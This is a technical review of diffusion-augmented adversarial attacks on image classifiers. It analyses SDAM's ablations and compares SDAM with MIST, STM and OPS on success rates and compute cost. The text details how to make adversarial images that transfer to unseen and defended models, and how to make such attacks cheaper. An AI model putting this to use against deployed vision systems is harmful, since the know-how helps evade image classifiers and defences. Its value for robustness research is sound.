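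Bansal and Grover also trained their classifiers on the generated pictures, which changed the classifiers' weights. SDAM does not change the surrogate's weights and uses the pictures only to change the inputs at which it computes gradients. SDAM also blends pictures, which Bansal and Grover did not do. The training method closest to SDAM's blending is mixup, which uses real images.

The gains in training appeared mainly on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches. If the analogy extends that far, the attack should gain most on victim models that differ most from the surrogate, such as adversarially trained ones. SDAM's lead over PAM is larger on adversarially trained models when measured in percentage points, but not when measured in odds.

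### The four ablations

Liu and colleagues varied four settings of SDAM-Fast one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the other three at their chosen values. They plotted the success rates as curves and described these trends on the six unseen victims:

| Setting | Value chosen | Effect on transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixing ratio η | 0.6 | rises up to 0.6, then falls |
| Number of pictures *n* | 20 | rises with more pictures |
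| Number of scale copies *m* | 5 | rises up to 5, then stays almost flat |
| Strength | 0.7 | rises on most victims up to 0.7, then falls on all six |

The mixing-ratio curve ends at η = 1, where SDAM-Fast becomes SIM. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, SIM averaged 64.6% on the ordinary victims and 30.2% on the adversarially trained ones, compared with 88.9% and 52.7% for SDAM-Fast. Blending in the generated images therefore added 24.3 and 22.5 points. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the blending itself matters, because both methods use the same surrogate, momentum and scale copies.

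The ablations do not show which property of the generated images matters. They all used generated images of the correct class, so none compared synthetic images with real ones or one class with another. The best value of one setting may also depend on another. At a lower strength, for example, the generated image looks more like the attacked image, so the best mixing ratio might be different.

Liu and colleagues also chose these values by their success on the same six victims used in the main results, and they mention no separate set of images for tuning. A real attacker could not tune the attack this way, because they would not know which images had fooled the victim. The baselines ran at their default settings, so the comparison could favour SDAM somewhat, but tuning four settings is unlikely to account for a lead of 12 points or more.

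### More gradients, or more different inputs?

SDAM computes at least three times as many gradients per iteration as any baseline. If the number of gradients were responsible for the gain, any way of adding more should help, and repeating an input should help as much as adding a new one.

Running the surrogate more times cannot alone explain the gain. At η = 1, all 20 blends would be identical, so SDAM-Fast would run the surrogate 100 times per iteration but get only five different gradients, each repeated 20 times, and their average would be exactly the same as SIM's. Adding more than five scale copies also increased the computation without improving transfer.

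Results for SIM suggest the same. With five scale copies, it transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2 67.3% of the time in Wang and colleagues' Admix paper. With 32 copies, it scored 67.7% in tests by PAM's developers. The 0.4-point difference means nothing in itself because the studies are separate, but a large benefit from the extra copies would probably have shown up.

More evaluations do help when the inputs differ. *Structure Invariant Transformation* introduced the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which cuts the image into nine blocks and alters each at random. Its success rate rose as Wang and colleagues increased the number of altered copies from one to 20, then levelled off. According to *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark, averaging over several copies can improve every kind of input augmentation. The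 benchmark allowed each attack only one copy per iteration, to limit computation. With one copy, scaling and mixing added nothing once the attack also dropped random patches of the perturbation.

Some of SDAM's lead over the baselines could come from averaging over more distinct inputs, regardless of what the pictures show. The ablation on the number of pictures fits this explanation, since SDAM-Fast improved on all six victim models as the number grew. Admix is a partial exception, because using more than three photographs lowered its success on ordinary victim models while still raising it on adversarially trained ones.

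SDAM may beat SDAM-Fast because it uses ten times as many different pictures. The number of gradients cannot explain the difference, since both compute 100 per iteration.

### Does the second picture need to show the same class?

A picture of the same class can make up a large share of the blend without adding evidence for a different label. If SDAM works for this reason, the best share should be larger for same-class pictures than for pictures of other classes, and switching to other classes should make the attack worse. The mixing-ratio ablation is consistent with the first prediction. SDAM-Fast did best when the second picture made up 40% of the blend, while Admix did best with a strength of about 0.2, which makes the second picture about one sixth of the blend.

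But another attack from November 2023 worked well with large shares of photographs from other classes. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, proposed MIST, which blends two images *x* and *x′* with a random share λ between 0.2 and 0.8. It treats both images as targets, but computes each one's gradient using only that image's own label. For *x*, this gives

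$$\lambda\,\nabla_u J(u,y),\qquad u=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x'.$$

This is SDAM's gradient for one generated picture without scale copies, except that λ replaces η and a photograph of another class replaces the generated picture. MIST also shifts the photograph at random before blending it in, and averages over 30 blends.

Wang and Yin tested these parts separately, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The table shows average success rates in percent on three convolutional networks and four transformers.

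| Second picture | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (MI-FGSM) | 72.0 | 30.8 |
| Photograph of another class, added as in Admix, without scale copies | 81.9 | 37.1 |
| Photograph of another class, half of each blend | 91.8 | 47.2 |
| Photograph of another class, random share of 20% to 80% | 95.4 | 54.2 |
| The same, with the photograph shifted at random | 98.7 | 72.0 |

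Blending in equal parts with unrelated photographs raised the success rate by 19.8 points on convolutional victims and 16.4 on transformers. Blending in a large share of a second picture can therefore help a great deal even when that picture is neither synthetic nor of the same class. These rates are not comparable with SDAM's, because the surrogate, the victims and the images are all different. Part of MIST's lead over Admix may also come from averaging over 30 blends instead of the usual three.

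These results also conflict with the Admix paper, where an ordinary mixup blend with the original label did worse than Admix. The number of blends may explain the difference. Giving the second picture a large share of the blend makes each gradient less reliable, and averaging over 30 pictures would remove more of the error than averaging over a few.

Wang and Yin's explanation of their result suggests that images of other classes would help more than images of the true class. They argue, using a toy problem with three classes and two linear classifiers, that an adversarial example transfers best when it lies near the point where the boundaries of the wrong classes meet. Both classifiers will then almost certainly reject the true label, even if their boundaries differ slightly. Photographs of other classes pull the attack towards that point, but a picture of the true class would not obviously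 do so. If this explanation carries over to large networks, SDAM might do better with pictures of the wrong class, though neither paper tests this.

It is also uncertain how well the surrogate recognises the generated pictures. In Bansal and Grover's tests, a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 79.3% of real photographs but only 55.9% of generated pictures. After they removed images that matched their labels poorly, the rates were 90.8% and 73.2%. Adamkiewicz and colleagues, who used plain class names as prompts, found that classifiers trained on photographs handled generated pictures fairly well. SDAM's pictures start from a real photograph and a plain prompt, so they may be easier to recognise than Bansal and Grover's. Running the surrogate on SDAM's pictures at each strength would show how well it recognises them, and whether transfer begins to fall at the strength where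 it stops recognising the class.

### Greater input diversity

Wang and colleagues argue in the SIA paper that more diverse inputs give better transfer as long as the image keeps its meaning. To test this, they measured how much each transformation changed the images using LPIPS, a score based on a neural network's internal features that is higher when two images look less alike. In attacks from ResNet-18 on Inception-v3, TIM changed its inputs least and had a success rate of 57.4%. SIM had an LPIPS score of 0.48 and a success rate of 79.3%, and Admix had 0.73 and 83.6%.

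Diversity would account for most of what Liu and colleagues observed. More pictures make the inputs more varied, and so does higher strength, up to a point. Diversity could also explain why SDAM, with 200 pictures, beats SDAM-Fast, with 20. The drop above a strength of 0.7 fits the condition that images must keep their meaning. SIA similarly improves as the number of blocks along each side rises to three, then gets slightly worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less consistent gradients.

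This explanation would fit almost any curve that rises and then falls, though, unless one can say beforehand how much change is too much. In addition, LPIPS measures how far the inputs are from the original, not how much they differ from one another, so an attack that darkened every copy in exactly the same way could score high without any variety among its inputs.

If SDAM works mainly because its inputs are diverse, the added images need not be synthetic, and the attack need not use a second image. SIA uses only the attacked image and, with ResNet-18 as surrogate, raised the average success rate on seven victim models from 59.7% for MI-FGSM to 92.1%. The problem with the earlier attacks that Liu and colleagues criticise for using real data may have been a lack of variety. The diversity explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has reported LPIPS scores or any other measure of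 diversity for SDAM's inputs.

### A weakened perturbation

Blending also shrinks the perturbation, so the surrogate receives a change of at most 9.6 where the victim receives 16. An attack that succeeds at 60% of its size during training might be stronger than it needs to be when the victim gets the full change. If so, the content of the second picture should matter little, and SDAM-Fast should work about as well at any strength.

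Weakening the perturbation might provide part of the gain, but it cannot explain why transfer varied with strength in the ablation. The mixing ratio stayed at 0.6 throughout, so the perturbation was always weakened by the same amount, yet transfer rose on most victim models up to a strength of 0.7 and then fell on all of them.

Wang and Yin's results support the same conclusion. Randomly varying the share between 20% and 80% weakens the perturbation as much on average as fixing it at 50%, but it raised attack success by 3.6 points on convolutional victim models and 7.0 on transformers. Shifting the photograph, which does not affect the size of the perturbation, added another 3.3 and 17.8 points.

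To isolate the weakening, one could replace the generated pictures with the clean image $x_0$. If δ is the perturbation so far, the blend becomes

$$0.6\,(x_0+\delta)+0.4\,x_0=x_0+0.6\,\delta.$$

The attack would then compute its gradient at a point 60% of the way from the clean image to the current one. This may not help, because Lin and colleagues' NI-FGSM attack does the opposite and transferred better than MI-FGSM with the same number of iterations. NI-FGSM first moves the image further in the direction of the accumulated gradient and computes the new gradient there.

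Running SDAM-Fast at a strength near zero would approximate this test, because its generated images would be almost copies of the clean image. SDAM at the same strength would instead copy the current image, including the perturbation, so its blends would contain the perturbation at almost full size, apart from whatever the autoencoder removed.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Liu and colleagues did not include a version of the attack that uses real photographs of the same class, which would directly test their central claim. Only the source of the pictures would change, while the mixing ratio, the number of pictures (20) and the number of scale copies (five) would stay the same. ImageNet's validation set has enough photographs for this, with 50 per class, and they would be a better choice than the training photographs, which the surrogate was trained on.

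Generated pictures at a strength of 0.7 share much of the attacked image's layout, while other photographs of the class do not. If the photographs did worse in this comparison, the reason could be either that they are real rather than generated or that their layout differs. Running SDAM-Fast at strength 1 too would help tell these explanations apart, because those pictures keep little or none of the original layout. The table lists this control and four others.

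| What to blend in | Compare with | Meaning of an equal success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 photographs of the same class | SDAM-Fast at strengths 0.7 and 1 | the pictures need not be synthetic |
| The same photographs, rebuilt by the autoencoder | the untouched photographs | the autoencoder's artifacts make no difference |
| 20 pictures generated with a different class in the prompt | SDAM-Fast | the class makes no difference |
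| The clean image | SDAM-Fast | weakening the perturbation is enough |
| 200 pictures generated in advance from the clean image, 20 per iteration | SDAM | the number of pictures explains SDAM's lead over SDAM-Fast |

The controls with untouched photographs and with the clean image need no image generation. At the gradient speeds estimated earlier, each would take about 25 minutes to three hours for 1,000 images on an RTX 3090, compared with eight hours or more for SDAM-Fast.

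The control with 200 pictures would take as long to run as SDAM. None of the ablations can replace it, because they all used SDAM-Fast. If the control's success rate fell between those of SDAM-Fast and SDAM, that would mean SDAM gains both from having more pictures and from basing them on the current image.

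## Can a cheaper image generator do the same job?

Stable Diffusion needs dozens of denoising steps to make one picture, while a style transfer network, which repaints a photograph to resemble a painting, needs a single forward pass. Shortly before SDAM appeared, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used such a network in an attack called the Style Transfer Method (STM). Liu and colleagues did not include STM among the baselines for SDAM.

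Like Liu and colleagues, Ge and colleagues drew an analogy with classifier training, but they focused on domain bias, the tendency of a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, to do badly on another, such as paintings. Training on several kinds of images reduces this bias. Earlier input transformations mostly turn a photograph into another photograph, so they expected an attack to transfer better if the surrogate also received the image in other styles.

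### Repainting the image in random styles

The network comes from Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues (2018), in *Style Augmentation*, who used it to vary training images. It turns a picture into feature maps, adjusts them to a style, and turns them back into a picture. A list of 100 numbers, the style vector *z*, determines the style. For a feature map *h*, the adjustment is

$$h'=a_z\,\frac{h-\mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{std}(h)}+b_z,$$

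where a small layer computes $a_z$ and $b_z$ from *z*. This changes texture, colour and contrast but keeps the shapes in the picture.

A second network usually computes *z* from a painting. Jackson and colleagues dropped that network and drew *z* at random from a normal distribution fitted to the style vectors of a large collection of paintings. Ge and colleagues simplified this further by using a standard normal distribution.

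At each iteration, STM repaints the current adversarial image *N* times, blends each result with the original, and adds noise:

$$x_s^{i}=\mathrm{ST}(x_t,z_i),\qquad \bar x_i=\gamma\,x+(1-\gamma)\,x_s^{i}+r_i,\qquad \bar g_{t+1}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\bar x_i}J(\bar x_i,y).$$

ST is the style network, γ is the share of the original image, and $r_i$ is random noise of up to βε per pixel in either direction. The average gradient then goes into the MI-FGSM update. Ge and colleagues set γ = 0.5, β = 2 and *N* = 20, so the noise can reach 32 brightness levels, twice the perturbation budget. Each iteration takes 20 gradient evaluations, compared with 32 for PAM and 100 for SDAM.

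STM computes its gradient with respect to the blend and applies it directly to the attacked image, so no gradient passes back through the style network. SDAM's formula doesn't specify whether a gradient passes back through its image generator. STM's algorithm is also ambiguous, because the *x* in the blend is the symbol for the clean image. Taken literally, half of each blend contains no perturbation, and the surrogate receives the perturbation only through the repainted half. Ge and colleagues may have meant the current attacked image.

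### Keeping the picture recognisable

Classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so repainting an image can remove much of what a classifier uses to recognise an object. The loss then no longer measures how close the attack is to changing the label, and following its gradient may not help the attack.

Ge and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They fine-tuned the style network so that classifiers would still recognise its output, and they blended each repainted picture with the original. The fine-tuning minimises

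$$L(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k\,J_k\big(\mathrm{ST}(x,z),y\big),$$

where $J_k$ is the loss of the *k*-th classifier and the weights $w_k$ are all 1/4. The four classifiers (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) stay fixed, and only the style network changes. It trained for 30 passes over 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

The ablation adds these parts one at a time, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The second column shows how often six ordinary classifiers, on average, recognised the pictures. The remaining columns show average attack success rates on three ordinary and three adversarially trained victim models. All figures are percentages, and all four attacks add the random noise.

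| Pictures used | Recognised | Success, ordinary | Success, adv. trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 91.5 | 52.9 | 18.9 |
| Repainted | 30.5 | 59.3 | 29.9 |
| Repainted by the fine-tuned network | 50.6 | 71.5 | 39.2 |
| The same, blended with the original | 81.6 | 87.8 | 60.9 |

Repainting alone helped a little, even though the classifiers recognised fewer than a third of the repainted images. Making the images more recognisable helped much more. But the original image transferred worst even though it is the most recognisable, so an attack seems to need both variety and a recognisable object.

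There is no result for blending without fine-tuning. Blending might make the fine-tuning largely unnecessary, which would save an attacker the preparation.

Two of the victim models, Inception-v4 and ResNet-101, were also used to fine-tune the style network, which gave the attack some information about them. This probably made little difference, because without blending, fine-tuning raised the success rate by 14.1 points on Inception-v4 and by 15.0 points on Inception-ResNet-v2, which was not used in the training.

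### Gains at equal numbers of gradients

The strongest baseline in Ge and colleagues' tests was S²IM, which splits the image into frequencies, randomly strengthens or weakens each one, and converts the result back into a picture. It also uses 20 copies per iteration, so the number of gradients cannot explain a difference between it and STM. These are average success rates in percent:

| Surrogate | S²IM, ordinary | STM, ordinary | S²IM, adv. trained | STM, adv. trained |
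| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 84.0 | 87.8 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 53.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 88.2 | 90.2 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 43.0 | 49.8 |

Ge and colleagues report an average margin for STM of 7.45 points on adversarially trained models, ranging from 3.4 points with Inception-v4 as the surrogate to 11.1 with Inception-v3. On ordinary victim models the average margin is only 1.6 points, and it is zero with Inception-v4. Their ablations and combined attacks used only Inception-v3, the surrogate with which STM has its largest margin.

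STM kept its advantage when the attack used Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 together as surrogates. Its average success rate on five unseen models was 90.3%, compared with 85.4% for S²IM. Against eight further defences, STM averaged 82.0%, S²IM 72.4% and Admix 61.6%. Against the purifier NRP, STM succeeded on 77.6% of the images and S²IM on 58.9%. SDAM's 18.0% on NRP is not comparable with these results because it came from a single surrogate.

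### STM and SDAM side by side

The two attacks have the same basic design but differ in these respects:

| | STM | SDAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the network changes | texture, colour and contrast | details of the content as well as texture |
| What it keeps | shapes and their positions | the broad layout |
| Label needed to make a picture | no | yes, in the prompt |
| Network passes per picture | 1 | about 35 denoising steps |
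| Share of the original or attacked image | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Added noise | up to 32 levels | none |
| Scale copies | none | 5 |
| Gradient evaluations per iteration | 20 | 100 |
| Preparation | fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled photographs | none |

Generating images without the label has limited benefit, because both attacks still need the label to compute the loss. It does avoid putting an ambiguous class name, such as "crane", into a prompt.

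Ge and colleagues also combined STM with SIM's scale copies, which makes it much more like SDAM. Both studies used 1,000 contest images, the same perturbation budget and the same number of iterations, so their results from Inception-v3 allow a rough comparison. The gradient counts for the combined attacks assume SIM's usual five copies.

| Attack | Tested by | Gradients per iteration | Ordinary | Adv. trained |
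| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIM | Liu and colleagues | 5 | 64.6 | 30.2 |
| SIM | Ge and colleagues | 5 | 67.2 | 32.5 |
| STM | Ge and colleagues | 20 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| SDAM-Fast | Liu and colleagues | 100 | 88.9 | 52.7 |
| SDAM | Liu and colleagues | 100 | 92.6 | 63.5 |
| S²IM with SIM | Ge and colleagues | 100 | 91.1 | 63.4 |
| STM with SIM | Ge and colleagues | 100 | 92.8 | 70.8 |

With scale copies, STM matched SDAM on ordinary victim models and beat it by 7.3 points on adversarially trained ones. S²IM, which uses no image generator, came within two points of SDAM on both with scale copies.

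The comparison slightly favours STM, since SIM itself scored two to three points higher in Ge and colleagues' tests. For DIM, the two studies differ by about ten points on ordinary victims, so their setups are not fully equivalent. With other surrogates, results are available only for STM without scale copies, and SDAM scored much higher. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, for example, SDAM averaged 74.3% on adversarially trained victims and STM averaged 53.8%. The evidence that a network that needs less compute can replace Stable Diffusion therefore comes from only one surrogate.

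Ge and colleagues give no running times. *SASSL* (2023), which describes a way of training classifiers with style transfer, reports that repainting cut the number of images its augmentation pipeline processed per second by about 20%. That test used small images in large batches on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks, so it suggests only that repainting takes little compute.

If repainting a picture takes about as long as one gradient evaluation, STM would need 0.6 to 4.3 seconds per attacked image at the gradient speeds used earlier. Adding five scale copies would raise this to between 1.7 and 13 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for SDAM.

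### How diffusion models get by with a few steps

An attacker who wants new content as well as new textures could keep a diffusion model and run it for fewer steps. Skipping steps without retraining the model makes the images worse. Removing all the noise at once is difficult because many different images are consistent with the same noisy input, and the network outputs a blurred average of them. Few-step generators are trained to remove more noise in each step, usually by distillation, in which a fast student model learns from a slow teacher.

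A consistency model learns to jump straight to the end of the denoising path. With random noise added only at the start, a diffusion model's denoising follows a fixed path from a noisy picture to a clean one. The consistency model *f* should return the same clean picture from every point on that path:

$$f(z_t,t)=z_0\quad\text{for every noise level } t.$$

During training, the teacher takes one small step along the path, and the student learns to give the same output before and after that step. At almost zero noise, the student must return its input unchanged. Otherwise, it could satisfy the training objective by returning the same picture for every input. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that latent consistency models apply this method to the compressed pictures that Stable Diffusion works on. An add-on called LCM-LoRA applies the method through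 small changes to an existing model's weights.

Adversarial distillation adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the student's pictures from real photographs or the teacher's pictures. The student learns to make pictures that the discriminator cannot distinguish from them. ("Adversarial" here refers to the two networks' opposing training objectives, not to adversarial examples.) A third approach, distribution matching, trains the student so that its pictures as a group have the same statistics as the teacher's.

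These methods differ most when they generate an image in a single network pass. Mao and colleagues compare them on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, using FID, which measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The original model scored 19.4 with 100 passes. With one pass, DMD2, which uses distribution matching, scored 19.0, the adversarially distilled SDXL-Turbo scored 24.6, and the consistency model scored 81.6. With four passes, the consistency model improved to 22.2.

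One-step consistency models have since become much better. *Image-Free Timestep Distillation via Continuous-Time Consistency with Trajectory-Sampled Pairs* (2025) reports an FID of 6.5 for its one-step model, which builds on consistency training, compared with 50.5 for the older SDXL consistency model on the same test.

*Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation* (Huang and Lim, 2026) reports speed and variety as well, for FLUX.2 klein, a model with four billion parameters. It measures variety by recall, which is how much of the variety in real pictures the generated ones cover, so higher is better.

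| Version | Network passes | Seconds per picture | FID | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 50 | 4.32 | 14.2 | 0.458 |
| Distilled | 4 | 0.74 | 15.7 | 0.441 |
| DMD2 | 1 | 0.19 | 17.8 | 0.422 |
| Huang and Lim's model | 1 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.448 |

The best one-step version is 19 times as fast as the original and loses little by either measure. The reduction in arithmetic can be even larger. *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation* (2026) reports 80 trillion operations for a 100-step picture and 1.6 trillion for a four-step one from a model of the same size. Taking fewer steps cuts the count by a factor of 25, and not running the network a second time for prompt guidance cuts it by another factor of two.

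For image-to-image generation, a fast generator must be able to start from a partly noised picture. A consistency model accepts any noise level, so it could denoise a picture noised at a strength of 0.7 in one pass. A one-step model trained to start only from pure noise could make pictures from the prompt, but it would need adapting to make them from the attacked image.

### When gradients take most of the time

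In the cost formula, SDAM makes one picture for every five gradient evaluations, and SDAM-Fast makes one for every 50. Gradients therefore take more time than generation when

$$c_{\text{gen}}<5\,c_{\text{grad}}\ \text{ for SDAM},\qquad c_{\text{gen}}<50\,c_{\text{grad}}\ \text{ for SDAM-Fast}.$$

If a gradient takes 1.4 milliseconds, the generator would have to make each picture in less than 7 milliseconds in SDAM, or less than 70 in SDAM-Fast. If a gradient takes 10.8 milliseconds, those limits rise to 54 and 540 milliseconds.

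In *BK-SDM*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2023) timed the parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an RTX 3090, generating one picture at a time. The denoising network took 1.28 seconds for 25 steps, or about 0.051 seconds per step. Encoding the prompt and decoding the finished picture added 0.13 seconds. The table applies these timings to a distilled model of the same size and omits the short time needed to compress the attacked image into a latent.

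| Denoising steps per picture | Seconds per picture | SDAM, seconds per attacked image | Share spent on gradients | SDAM-Fast, seconds per attacked image | Share spent on gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 1.92 | 386–395 | under 3% | 40–49 | 4–22% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 68–78 | 2–14% | 8–17 | 17–62% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 38–47 | 4–23% | 5–14 | 28–75% |

The first row is somewhat above the earlier estimates because those assumed batches of pictures.

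With a few-step generator, computing gradients could take most of SDAM-Fast's time if the surrogate is slow. In SDAM, generating images would take most of the time even at one step. But with a one-step generator, SDAM could generate new images at every iteration in about the time SDAM-Fast now takes with 35 steps.

With four surrogates, 1,000 gradient evaluations take about 67 seconds by the earlier estimate. SDAM takes the same time to generate its images with a four-step model and just over half that time with a one-step model.

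At one step, the prompt encoder and image decoder take 0.13 of the 0.18 seconds in Kim and colleagues' timings, so cutting steps can save little more time unless the decoder also becomes faster. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids the decoder by generating pixels directly. Its distilled model made a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in 0.20 seconds on an H100 graphics card, compared with 0.95 seconds for the distilled version that worked on latents.

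Nobody appears to have published a test of few-step generators in this attack. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes STM, which averages 73.0%, but no input transformation that mixes in diffusion-generated images.

FID cannot predict the outcome of such a test, because an overlay need not look realistic. Flat colours improved PAM, and STM's repainted pictures helped even when classifiers seldom recognised them. A loss of variety might matter more than a loss of realism. The recall figures cover pictures from many prompts, while SDAM needs 20 different pictures from one prompt and one photograph, so a distilled model could score well on recall and still produce 20 similar pictures.

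### A stored pool of pictures for each class

Generating a pool of pictures for each class once and reusing it for every image of that class would also save time. Each attacked image would then require only the gradient computation, which takes about 1.4 to 11 seconds with one surrogate.

A pool of 20 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would hold 20,000 pictures, as many as SDAM-Fast generates for the 1,000 contest images. It would therefore reduce the number of pictures to generate only when an attacker has more than 1,000 images. By the timings above, filling the pool would take about 11 hours with 35 steps per picture and one hour with a single step. A pool of 200 per class would let the attack draw a different 20 at every iteration, as SDAM does. Generating it would take ten hours at one step per picture, and storing it uncompressed would require about 54 GB.

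An attacker could also fill the pool with images from a generator trained on ImageNet's own classes. Such a model takes a class number instead of a prompt, so it doesn't confuse the two kinds of crane. One-step versions are now very good. *From Structure to Detail* (2025) reports an FID of 2.26 for a one-step model, comparable to the score of its 250-step teacher, and Mao and colleagues list a one-step model at 1.72. Both models produce images of 256 by 256 pixels, which the attacker would have to enlarge.

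However, pool pictures cannot share the attacked image's layout, since the attacker makes them before having the image. They resemble Stable Diffusion's output at a strength near 1. In the ablation by Liu and colleagues, success fell on all six unseen victim models above a strength of 0.7. If that decline continues up to 1, attacks using a pool of 20 pictures per class would transfer less well than SDAM-Fast at its chosen setting. Pictures with a different layout might work better at another mixing ratio, though.

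A larger pool would provide new pictures at every iteration without extra computation per image, and this variety might make up for the lost layout. MIST's success with randomly shifted photographs of other classes also suggests that a matching layout is not essential.

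## How do the gains stand against newer attacks and at equal computation?

PAM was usually the strongest baseline in the tests of SDAM, but it ranks 13th of the 19 input transformation attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which does not include SDAM. SDAM's lead over PAM is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with today's best attacks.

### One protocol for every attack

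Wang and colleagues ran every attack on the same 1,000 contest images, shrunk from 299 to 224 pixels a side, with the usual perturbation budget, step size and ten iterations. The surrogate was ResNet-50. They tested the adversarial images on eight ordinary models, four convolutional networks (including ResNet-50 itself) and four vision transformers, and on five defences: an adversarially trained model, HGD, RS, NRP and DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

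Each attack's overall score is the average of all 13 results, including the one on the surrogate. Since almost every attack fools its surrogate nearly every time, including that result raises the averages of weak attacks more than those of strong ones. Leaving it out lowers PAM's average by 3.7 points and that of OPS, the best attack, by 0.7. The table gives both averages, in percent, and two more computed from the individual results.

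| Attack | All 13 models | Without the surrogate | Four transformers | Five defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIM | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| PAM | 55.8 | 52.1 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| DEM | 68.1 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 50.2 |
| STM | 73.0 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 59.3 |
| BSR | 74.0 | 71.9 | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| L2T | 76.4 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 59.2 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 | 82.0 |

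PAM trails OPS by 35 points overall and by almost 50 on transformers, on which SDAM was not tested. Some of the attacks that beat PAM are older than SDAM, including DEM, which dates from 2020, and S²IM, which dates from 2022 and averages 68.7%. Liu and colleagues cite the paper that introduced DEM but do not use DEM as a baseline.

Attacks that don't rely on input transformations can also score well. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, averages 86.4%. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking such methods alongside input transformations, because an attacker can use both at once.

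### How BSR, L2T and OPS alter the image

BSR (block shuffle and rotation) cuts the image into four blocks, shuffles them, and rotates each by a random angle of up to 24 degrees. It usually averages the gradient over 20 such copies. Different classifiers focus on different parts of an image, so BSR keeps disrupting the surrogate's attention pattern to prevent the attack from depending on it.

L2T chooses its transformations during the attack. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, gave it a pool of 100 operations, such as particular rotations, crops and rescalings. At each iteration, L2T draws *L* chains of two operations, applies each chain to the attacked image, and averages the gradients. It then adjusts the probability of drawing each operation. If $P(\varphi_l)$ is the product of the probabilities of the two operations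 in chain $\varphi_l$, the adjustment is

$$p\leftarrow p+\rho\,\nabla_p\,\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}P(\varphi_l)\,J\big(\varphi_l(x_{t+1}),y\big),$$

where ρ is a small learning rate. An operation gains most when its chains leave the surrogate with a high loss, so L2T increasingly favours transformations under which the attack is already working.

Zhu and colleagues compared L2T with choosing transformations at random. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the average success rate was 90.0% for L2T and 52.4% for random choice. They concluded that an attack has to choose its transformations carefully.

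OPS casts doubt on that conclusion because it chooses at random and scores higher. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, wanted to sample many slightly different versions of the surrogate, each made by putting a transformation in front of it. At each iteration, OPS draws $N_e$ random noise patterns δ and, for each of them, $N_p$ random transformations *o*:

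$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{1}{N_eN_p+1}\Big[\nabla_{x_t}J(x_t,y)+\sum_{\delta}\sum_{o}\nabla_{x_t}J\big(o(x_t+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The noise can reach three times the perturbation budget, or 48 brightness levels. Each transformation is a chain of one to four basic operations, including SIM's scaling, DIM's resizing and padding, and common training-image augmentations. Mixing short and long chains gives the attack both mild and severe alterations.

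Over ten iterations, OPS computes 260 gradients with five noise patterns and five transformations, 1,010 with ten of each, and 9,010 with 30 of each. Guo and colleagues tested all three settings with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. OPS's average success rates on seven ordinary victims were 81.1%, 88.1% and 91.3%, compared with 79.0% for L2T and 74.7% for BSR at their own default settings. The smallest OPS setting beat L2T on all seven, but by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on three of them.

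Some of that advantage comes from more computation. L2T used ten chains per iteration in its main experiments, while the smallest of these OPS settings uses 26 gradients. Wang and colleagues give each attack's settings only in the code that accompanies their benchmark, and their table lists no gradient counts. The table therefore doesn't show how much of OPS's 15-point lead over L2T comes from a better method and how much from more computation.

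### Why SDAM's scores do not belong in this table

SDAM's scores are not directly comparable with BSR's. SDAM scored above 90% on every ordinary victim in its own tests, while BSR's average of 74.0% includes four transformers and five defences. The surrogates and image sizes also differ.

Results can differ widely even with the same surrogate and victim. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, and Liu, Ye and colleagues both used SIA, which alters each block of an image separately, to attack the ensemble-trained Inc-v3ens3 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They used the same perturbation budget and number of iterations, and almost the same number of copies per iteration (20 and 21). SIA succeeded 61.6% of the time in the first study and 90.9% in the second.

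Differences in model weights may explain part of such gaps. Wang and colleagues point out that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights were trained with stronger augmentation and resist attacks better, so two papers can both name "ResNet-50" but test models of different robustness.

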